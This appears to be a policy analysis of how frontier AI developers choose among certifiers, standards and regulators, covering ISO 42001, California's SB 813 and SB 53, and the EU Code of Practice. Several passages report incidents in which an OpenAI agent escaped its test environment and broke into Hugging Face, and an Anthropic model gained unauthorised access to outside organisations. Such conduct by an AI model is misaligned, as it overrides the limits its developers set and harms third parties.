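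ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, requires an organisation to assign responsibilities for AI, assess risks, keep records and correct problems. A private certifier checks compliance and issues a certificate, as one did for Anthropic in January 2025. The company chooses and pays the certifier, so it could shop for a lenient one, though accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The standard does not limit what a model may be able to do, so two developers could both hold the certificate even if one released a far more dangerous model than the other.

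The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is looser still. It is voluntary guidance on how to govern, map, measure and manage risks, and NIST issues no certificates for it. But a Texas law in force since January 2026 helps a company defend itself if it finds and fixes its own violation while substantially complying with the NIST framework or another recognised one, so the company can choose which framework to follow.

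| Standard | What it covers | Who judges | What it establishes about a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU harmonised standards | High-risk AI systems | The company, or an outside body for some products | Nothing directly; it applies to systems built on the model |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | A private certifier the company hires | The developer has procedures, whatever the model can do |
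| NIST framework | An organisation's handling of AI risks | The company itself | Nothing that an outsider has checked |

Industry groups have nonetheless urged lawmakers to rely on established standards bodies. When California considered creating new certifiers in 2025, the trade association TechNet asked it to build on ISO and the American National Standards Institute instead, and complained that industry might be underrepresented in the new organisations. In effect, TechNet was asking for a forum where companies have more influence. The California Chamber of Commerce made a reasonable argument for the same approach when it opposed a later version of the plan, saying that established bodies can draw on thousands of specialists, while California would have given the job to a commission of seven.

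### Certificates in exchange for protection from liability

The most detailed plan for AI certifiers would give their certificates a legal value of their own. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme that would work as follows:

1. A government commission licenses private certifiers that have technical competence and are independent of the industry.
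2. A developer chooses a certifier, adopts its safety and security standards, and undergoes an audit every year.
3. While it is certified, the developer is protected from tort claims (civil claims for injury or damage) over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. The protection lapses if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
4. A certifier can withdraw the protection from a developer that breaks its standards.
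5. The commission can revoke the licence of a negligent certifier, and all of that certifier's clients then lose their protection.

Ball wants the commission to license several certifiers so that they compete. He argues that a single regulator tends to add rules and costs over time, while competing certifiers would have to keep theirs down. They could also try different methods, such as automated monitoring by AI agents, or specialise in open-weight models. The idea comes largely from *Regulatory Markets*, a paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in which companies must choose a regulator but may switch.

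Ball offers developers protection from liability as an incentive to join, but he also thinks tort law is a poor fit for frontier AI. A victim of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and Ball would treat AI developers the same way, since their models have even more possible uses. Otherwise, he argues, judges and juries without expertise would write the first safety standards case by case. He adds that only about half of the compensation in tort cases reaches the victims.

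California's Senate Bill 813 would have put a similar scheme into law. Its main sponsor was Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow. As it stood in March 2025, the bill would have let the state attorney general designate private certifiers. A certificate would have been a defence against any claim for injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct. This protection was broader than the one Ball proposed.

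The California Senate Judiciary Committee staff who analysed SB 813 were unconvinced by the bill. Their analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but keeps its cars on the road. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer. Companies would even have a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about them might make the harm intentional. The analysis also warns of a race to the bottom, because certifiers that compete for clients have an incentive to lower their standards.

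Lerner and Tirole's model helps explain why this objection is strong. A developer that wants customers' trust needs a certifier they respect, but one that wants protection from lawsuits can use any licensed certifier, since the protection is the same. Ball expects corporate customers to care about a certifier's reputation as well, and some would. But the larger the legal reward, the less customers' opinions affect the developer's choice.

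The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could rebut with evidence. Later versions dropped the protection.

### What lawmakers passed in 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final bill on 9 September 2026. The full text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria for "independent verification organisations" by January 2028. Developers do not have to use a verifier. A verifier may charge the developer it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result. In a lawsuit, an audit under the state's criteria is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the original bill, had said courts could already do something close to this.

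Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from conducting audits covered by state law. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. The Business Software Alliance opposed both laws, arguing that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing.

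Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to do so. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. State authorities can see the report, and the developer must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which suggests that developers do not always seek the lightest regime. But the act leaves each developer to write its own safety framework, so passing the audit does not mean that a model is safe by any common measure.

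| Place | Status | Is an audit compulsory? | Who may audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Signed in July 2026 | Yes, every year | An independent auditor the developer hires |
| California | Signed in September 2026 | No | Verifiers the state designates; registered auditors from 2029 |
| Connecticut | Passed by the legislature in 2026 | No, pilot scheme | Up to five verifiers the state approves |
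| Virginia | Signed in April 2026 | No, study only | Not yet decided |
| US Congress | Discussion draft of June 2026 | Yes | Verifiers that CAISI licenses |

Connecticut's pilot is closest to Ball's idea of a small licensed market, except that, according to Fathom, the state sets the safety standards. Certifiers that share a common standard can still differ in how strictly they apply it, as the bank supervisors did, but they cannot compete by writing easier rules.

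The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would make verifiers immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. This could persuade cautious firms to become verifiers. It would also remove one of the few reasons verifiers have to fear approving too much, leaving the licensing agency to do most of the work of preventing lax approvals.

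### Can a government keep certifiers strict?

To prevent a race to the bottom, Ball proposes that when a certifier loses its licence, every company it certified loses its protection. If a certifier loses its licence because it audited company B's model carelessly and the model then caused a disaster, company A loses its protection too, so neither company should want to join a certifier known to be lax.

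The strength of this deterrent depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose a lax certifier saves a developer $30 million a year compared with a strict one, and losing the shield would cost the developer $500 million. The developer does better with the strict certifier only if the lax one has more than a 6 percent chance of losing its licence each year. Ball calls the measure a blunt instrument, designed so that governments use it only for serious misconduct, so the chance of revocation for ordinary leniency would probably be well below 6 percent.

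Governments may also hesitate to close a certifier that many companies depend on. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it over its work for the energy company Enron. Its collapse left four large firms to audit most of the world's big companies. Prosecutors settled with one of the four, KPMG, in 2005 over its sale of unlawful tax shelters rather than risk a second collapse. The AI audit market is much smaller. Fathom told California's legislators in 2025 that only a handful of organisations, including itself, could qualify as certifiers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later version of the bill, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), quotes industry groups that call the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent".

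Narrower penalties are more credible. In 2015 the US Securities and Exchange Commission barred S&P for a year from rating one type of commercial mortgage security, after finding that it had misled investors about how it rated such securities. S&P kept the rest of its business, and issuers could turn to its rivals. But the regulator first had to notice the misconduct, and according to the Senate analysis, it was doubtful that California's attorney general had the staff or expertise to monitor AI certifiers continuously. The draft in Congress would put CAISI, which tests models itself, in charge of licensing. CAISI would get $100 million a year for all its work and could charge fees.

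Who pays the certifier also matters. California bans fees that depend on the result, but a certifier still knows that a disappointed client may not return. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal suggests government or pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer for their income.

California's law also leaves the same gap that the FDA left with ethics boards. A designated verifier must report each year on its methods, funding and any governance changes, but it does not have to report that a developer dropped it after an unfavourable draft, and the next verifier does not have to ask. US listed companies, by contrast, must announce a change of auditor within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the old one. The state agency could still add a similar duty to the criteria it must publish by 2028.

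## The EU Code of Practice: signing, signing in part and refusing

California will let a developer choose its auditor. The EU does not let a frontier developer choose its supervisor, but it does let the developer choose how to prove that it complies with the law. The developer can sign the Code of Practice, sign part of it, or refuse and prove compliance another way. It can also keep a model out of the EU, which is the only one of these options that removes the legal duty.

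### One supervisor for general-purpose models

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A company does this when it first supplies the model there in the course of business, even free of charge.

Only the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, supervises general-purpose models, so there is no counterpart to the GDPR's one-stop shop. Developers from outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative in a member state, but their choice of state doesn't affect who investigates them.

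National authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as recruitment software that a German company builds on somebody else's model. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

The AI Act's regulatory sandboxes leave more room for forum shopping. Each member state must set up at least one, where companies test a new AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, reviewed the preparations of all 27 countries and warned that differing approaches could lead to "sandbox arbitrage". A company could take its system to the country whose officials interpret the Act most generously and then sell it across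 the EU. The company would benefit because the Act protects sandbox participants from fines under it if they follow the authority's guidance in good faith.

But companies may not find sandboxes attractive enough to shop around for one. As Ahern points out, the authority cannot relax the law for participants, taking part does not give them a presumption of conformity, and companies worry about confidentiality. The warning is also still a forecast, since member states now have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes.

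### What the 2026 amendments changed

That extension came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines*. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The package postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It did not postpone enforcement against developers of general-purpose models, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) notes.

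The AI Office already supervised products whose maker had also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. A corporate group might have avoided this supervision by putting the model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another. A less noticed amendment in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prevents this by giving the AI Office exclusive power over such products even if different companies in the same group developed the model and the product. The Omnibus also gives the office exclusive power over AI built into very large online platforms. National authorities still supervise a few areas, including critical infrastructure and banks.

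A developer could still bring a product under a national authority by letting an independent company build and sell it. The developer would have to share the revenue and would still answer to the AI Office for the model.

The package also limits providers' choice of certifier. Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment before sale. If the AI Office supervises such a system, its provider must apply to the Commission, which assigns the work to a certifier. The provider pays the certifier but does not choose it, so the certifier has less reason to please the provider. Few frontier products need this kind of assessment, but the arrangement is a practical solution to the problem of lax certifiers, which US states have mostly not addressed.

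### What a signature brings

The Commission published the Code of Practice, which independent experts had drafted, on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters:

- **Transparency** provides a standard form for documenting a model.
- **Copyright** covers policies for obeying EU copyright law, such as respecting a website's refusal to let AI companies copy its content.
- **Safety and Security** is meant for the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Signers write a safety framework, assess severe dangers such as help with biological weapons, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

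Signing the Code changes how a developer shows that it meets its duties under the Act, but not the duties themselves. In its general FAQ on the Code, the European Commission says it will focus on whether signers adhere to the Code. A developer that does not sign must show compliance by other adequate means and report them to the AI Office. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares the developer's own measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. A developer can sign at any time, leave out a chapter, or withdraw its signature.

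The Code is therefore the standard even for developers that reject it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expected providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way".

Refusing could still save money. Suppose that following the Code costs a developer €20 million a year, while its own safety programme costs €12 million. Refusing also adds €3 million for the gap analysis and extra requests, which leaves a saving of €5 million. If the developer has worldwide revenue of €20 billion, the maximum fine of 3 percent would be €600 million. If refusing raises the chance of that fine by one percentage point a year, the expected cost is €6 million, which is more than the saving. Refusal pays only if the developer is confident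 that the AI Office will accept its substitute or will seldom impose large fines.

### Who signed and who refused

In April 2026, the Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 companies that had signed the whole Code. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, along with many small firms that don't train frontier models.

Some of the large signers had reservations. Google's president of global affairs warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could harm European competitiveness, TechInformed reported. Microsoft said it was signing to build trust in its models, but called for a simpler Act. Anthropic said the Code reflected principles of transparency and safety that it had long supported, and OpenAI announced its decision alongside plans to expand in Europe. Mistral agreed to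 sign within days of its chief executive and other European business leaders asking for a two-year pause in the Act.

xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and Code would harm innovation, and it accused the copyright provisions of overreach. If xAI had simply wanted less work, this would be an odd choice, because the safety chapter contains ten of the Code's 12 commitments. But the company may have seen more legal risk in the other two chapters. AI developers were facing many copyright lawsuits at the time, and a signed promise about training data might have been useful to the plaintiffs.

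Meta refused the whole Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). If he was right, a company that signs has to do more than the Act requires, and Meta chose the lighter option for a reason it stated openly. The Commission holds that the Code is a way of meeting the Act's requirements. Either way, Meta remained under the same law and supervisor, so its refusal is a weaker form of forum shopping than a bank's change of charter.

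Refusing also had few immediate consequences for Meta. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This covers the versions of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, that it had already released there.

No Chinese developer appears on the list. TechInformed noted their absence without reporting a reason, but some may have had less to gain from signing. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter (a number in the model that is used at each step) and each token (a fragment of text). DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had 37 billion active parameters and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

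6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is a third of the threshold, so the safety duties would not have applied automatically, although the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. The Act also excuses developers of open-source models without systemic risk from some paperwork, but DeepSeek must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data if it supplies the model in the EU.

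### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to answer a request can itself lead to a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

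The detailed rules go further than many voluntary testing agreements. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may demand the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. They can also require the developer to switch off logs that would show what the evaluators tested. In an urgent case, the Commission can block a model before opening formal proceedings.

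It is less certain that the AI Office has enough people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An earlier Agence Europe report, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, counted 40 people working on AI safety. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers to be used if discussions fall short.

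### First requests and the Hugging Face incident

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It says a second group of more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) also puts the number of companies in the dozens. If a company doesn't answer, the AI Office can send a second demand and then impose a fine.

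The requests followed two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both developers. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific advisers on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

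Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers say this exemption covers the two companies' tests. The Commission can reply that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent inside another company's computers is clearly operating in such conditions. But the Act's definition of such testing is written for planned trials, and nobody planned these break-ins. The Act does apply in some ways before release, since a developer must notify the Commission once it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models.

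This dispute matters more for forum shopping than whether a developer signs the Code. If the exemption covers such incidents, a developer can keep a dangerous model outside most of the Act by not releasing it, while its own staff and agents still use it.

Public accounts have so far described requests for information rather than fines, and they give little support to the idea that signers get gentler treatment. The two developers that Euronews named, OpenAI and Anthropic, had both signed the whole Code. The AI Office seems to have selected companies by their conduct. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers received no safety request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

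This is not a fair test of the promise to signers, because the incidents would have drawn attention to OpenAI and Anthropic in any case. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, so it is also unknown whether Meta received more questions than Google did.

xAI's partial signature did not protect Grok from other EU laws either. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, after manipulated sexual images appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

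### Keeping a product out of the EU

A developer that does not want to meet the AI Act's requirements can keep its model off the EU market. The best-documented cases of withholding AI products predate the general-purpose rules, and the companies mostly blamed other laws:

| Product | What the company did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Launched in the US and Britain in March 2023, in the EU that July | The Irish privacy regulator wanted more information first |
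| Apple Intelligence | Held back from the EU in 2024, released on iPhones there in April 2025 | Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, which makes large platforms open up to rivals |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Licences of 2024 and 2025 excluded people and companies based in the EU | Meta cited unpredictable European regulation |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Launched in December 2024 without the EU or Britain, added both in February 2025 | OpenAI gave no detailed reason |

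Three of the four products arrived within a year, and an example shows why delay is more common than permanent withdrawal. Suppose a new feature earns €40 million a month worldwide, including €6 million from the EU, and preparing it for EU rules takes three extra months. Delaying the launch everywhere would cost €120 million, while delaying it only in the EU would cost €18 million. If the preparation costs €30 million, the company recovers that after five months of EU sales, so it has good reason to launch there late rather than not at all.

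In the most revealing case, Meta told Axios in July 2024 that its concern was how the GDPR applied to training data, not the AI Act. Yet it planned to release the same model in Britain, where privacy law was almost identical, because it saw less regulatory uncertainty there. If this was the real reason, Meta was choosing between regulators more than between rules. Its statement is direct evidence of motive, but Meta was also campaigning for looser EU rules, and withholding the model from Europeans gave it a useful argument.

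The exclusion was also incomplete. Meta's licence barred European companies from using the models directly but let European consumers use products that contained them. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway takes on the model provider's duties. Meta's licence may not count as a clear exclusion, since it allowed for European users.

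Developers sometimes restrict a release for reasons other than avoiding regulation. Anthropic at first limited its Mythos model to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities, and later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access.

### Pledges with no law behind them

Developers can also sign international pledges, which carry no fines and have no supervisor. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later. The signers included OpenAI, Google and Meta as well as companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to a TVC News report on the following summit.

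Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu accepted the Seoul commitments, but neither signed the EU Code a year later. The two documents overlap a good deal on safety. The main differences are that the Code also covers copyright and documentation, and that a regulator will check whether signers follow it. Their choices suggest that some developers object less to promising safety measures than to having an authority check them, although Meta's stated objections were to the Code's content.

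The G7's reporting framework is less demanding than the EU Code. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they follow the code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round in April 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but not Meta or xAI. Nobody verifies the answers, so a company can take part without changing what it does.

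Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Call provides for outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Google and Meta did not sign. Google had already signed the far more demanding EU Code, so its absence is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid strict rules.

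*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how well companies keep such promises. It turned eight commitments from 2023 into a detailed scoring system and applied it to the public disclosures of the 16 companies that had made them. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so publicly would also score zero, because the study measures only what outsiders can confirm. A voluntary pledge doesn't oblige a developer to provide the missing evidence, but the AI Office can ask for it, and did so in its first requests.

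## California, New York and Washington: getting one set of rules to count for another

A month after the EU published its Code of Practice, OpenAI asked California to accept a signature on the code in place of compliance with the state's own rules. This kind of recognition helps a developer if the other regime is less strict or if the developer already has to follow it. California included a much narrower form of recognition in the law it passed that autumn. The larger dispute has since moved to Washington, where Congress could replace the state laws with a single federal one.

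### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning toward that total. It places fuller duties on a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

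Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A large developer has to:

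- publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets;
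- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not retaliate against them.

Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but the clause on civil penalties mentions only large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far below the AI Act's maximum fine, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The developer also writes its own framework, so it can reduce its risk of violating it by promising less.

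Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York followed it closely. New York's legislature had passed a different version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) lists the main changes: a $500 million revenue test instead of computing-cost thresholds, lower penalties, and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

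Two remaining differences matter for forum shopping. First, the RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so it covers a developer that offers its model there even if it has no office in the state. SB 53's definitions don't mention location. Second, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules as well as enforce them. California's agencies have much less. Its Department of Technology, for example, can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. New York's duties could therefore grow without another vote, and the two laws, which nearly match in January 2027, may soon diverge.

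### OpenAI's letter to Governor Newsom

On 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) did not name the bill but asked California to treat frontier developers as compliant with state requirements if they signed "a parallel regulatory framework" like the EU Code or entered into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI had already committed to both.

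Lehane mainly argued that California would be duplicating work, since the Code already contained requirements similar to many that the state was considering. He said federal testers could also draw on classified information and national security expertise that a state does not have. He added that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey US state laws and would benefit if their American competitors faced inconsistent ones. He also asked California to exempt smaller developers. In its own summary of the letter, OpenAI (2025) said 1,000 AI bills were moving through state legislatures that year and warned of a patchwork of state rules.

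The three options would have imposed quite different duties. The last column of the table is based on OpenAI's description of its agreement with CAISI as a commitment to evaluations of national security capabilities.

| Duty | SB 53 | Signing the EU Code | Agreement with CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write it, publish it, follow it | Write it, follow it, give it to the AI Office; publish a summary only where managing the risk requires it | None |
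| Report on each new model | Published by the day of release | Sent to the AI Office | None |
| Internal deployment | Regular risk summaries to the state | No separate regular report | None |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state | Report to the AI Office | None |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection and a right to sue | A promise not to retaliate | None |
| Government testing | None | The AI Office may test under the AI Act | Yes, while the agreement lasts |
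| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines under the AI Act, since August 2026 | None |

Lehane asked for either route to suffice, so a developer could have taken the lighter one. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, could have met California's requirements with a CAISI agreement alone. The letter did not address partial signing, so it is unclear what xAI's signature on a single chapter would have counted for.

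The main objection is that a developer can sign the Code without complying with it. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer that signed the Code and then concealed a serious incident would still have satisfied California's requirements, because the state would have accepted the signature. Only the AI Office could have acted, and it had no power to impose fines until seven months after SB 53 took effect. Unlike a statute, the Code and an agreement with CAISI are also commitments the developer could withdraw from.

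An early dispute shows what California would have given up. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI's latest model release violated SB 53, and OpenAI denied it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Whatever the claim's merits, OpenAI had to respond that it had complied with the law. If Newsom had accepted the proposal, OpenAI could have pointed to its signature instead.

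OpenAI's argument about testing had some merit. SB 53 does not require any government to examine a model, so a developer could comply on paper while a CAISI test might have found a real danger. That is a reason to add a test to the duties the state imposes, but not to replace them with one. The complaint about duplication was also reasonable when applied to the Code. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that US states and other countries agree on the broad outline of frontier rules but differ on definitions and scope, and a company has to pay lawyers to track such differences. But duplication cannot explain the half of the request that concerned CAISI, because a CAISI agreement hardly overlaps with SB 53.

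Developers can avoid much of the duplicate paperwork even when one set of rules doesn't count for another. SB 53 lets them put the required disclosures in a larger document, such as the model card they already publish. AESOP Academy (2026) reports that on 29 May 2026 OpenAI published a single framework that maps its practices to both SB 53 and the EU Code. The argument about small companies was also weak, at least against the law as enacted, because its thresholds exclude almost every startup.

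### The recognition clause in SB 53

The legislature amended SB 53 on 5 September 2025, as a California Legislature analysis records, and the final text did not include the exemption OpenAI wanted. It did include a clause that recognises equivalent federal standards, but only for incident reporting. It works like this:

1. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require reports to California.
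2. A developer tells the office that it intends to comply by following the designated standard.
3. California then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California law.
5. If the federal standard is no longer good enough, the office must revoke the designation.

If a designated federal rule gives developers ten days to report an incident, a developer that has opted in and reports on day 12 has violated California law, even though the state's own 15-day deadline has not passed. Opting in lets the developer file one report instead of two, but the developer cannot use the clause to escape enforcement. The clause recognises actual compliance with other rules, whereas OpenAI's proposal would have recognised a promise to comply.

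The clause does not cover the act's other requirements. Under a general provision, the act's duties apply in addition to those under other laws, so a framework published in Brussels or a test in Washington does not replace anything California requires.

The clause has probably had little use so far, because there is little for it to apply to. In September 2026 OpenAI was still asking Congress for mandatory reporting of serious AI incidents. Federal guidance would be enough in principle, but it would have to be roughly as strict as California's rules, or stricter. Agreeing on what counts as an incident can also take years. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading for the Institute for Security and Technology of OpenAI's federal proposals, Khan (2026) points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that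 law, a reportable incident still had no settled definition.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

A year after the letter, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 tougher. It had not supported the bill until Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, but it then backed the New York and Illinois laws. On 21 August 2026 it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The company's post, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

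The request followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, which SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report. The act covers internal deployment, and its incident form includes a question about whether a model was in internal use, but the break-in fell outside its definition of an incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count only if it does so in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion can therefore go unreported.

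OpenAI's own federal proposals had a similar gap. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, called for reports of incidents involving "deployed models". The events of July evidently changed OpenAI's position. It is less clear whether California could act on the request, which came in the last days of the legislative session. None of the four California bills that OpenAI endorsed on 9 September was an amendment to SB 53.

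A developer could have commercial reasons to ask for stricter rules, though one simply shopping for the lightest regime would not. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the new duties could form a "moat" around established companies because smaller ones would struggle to pay for them. OpenAI had argued in 2025 that large firms could absorb such costs and young ones often could not. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary even if they favored established companies.

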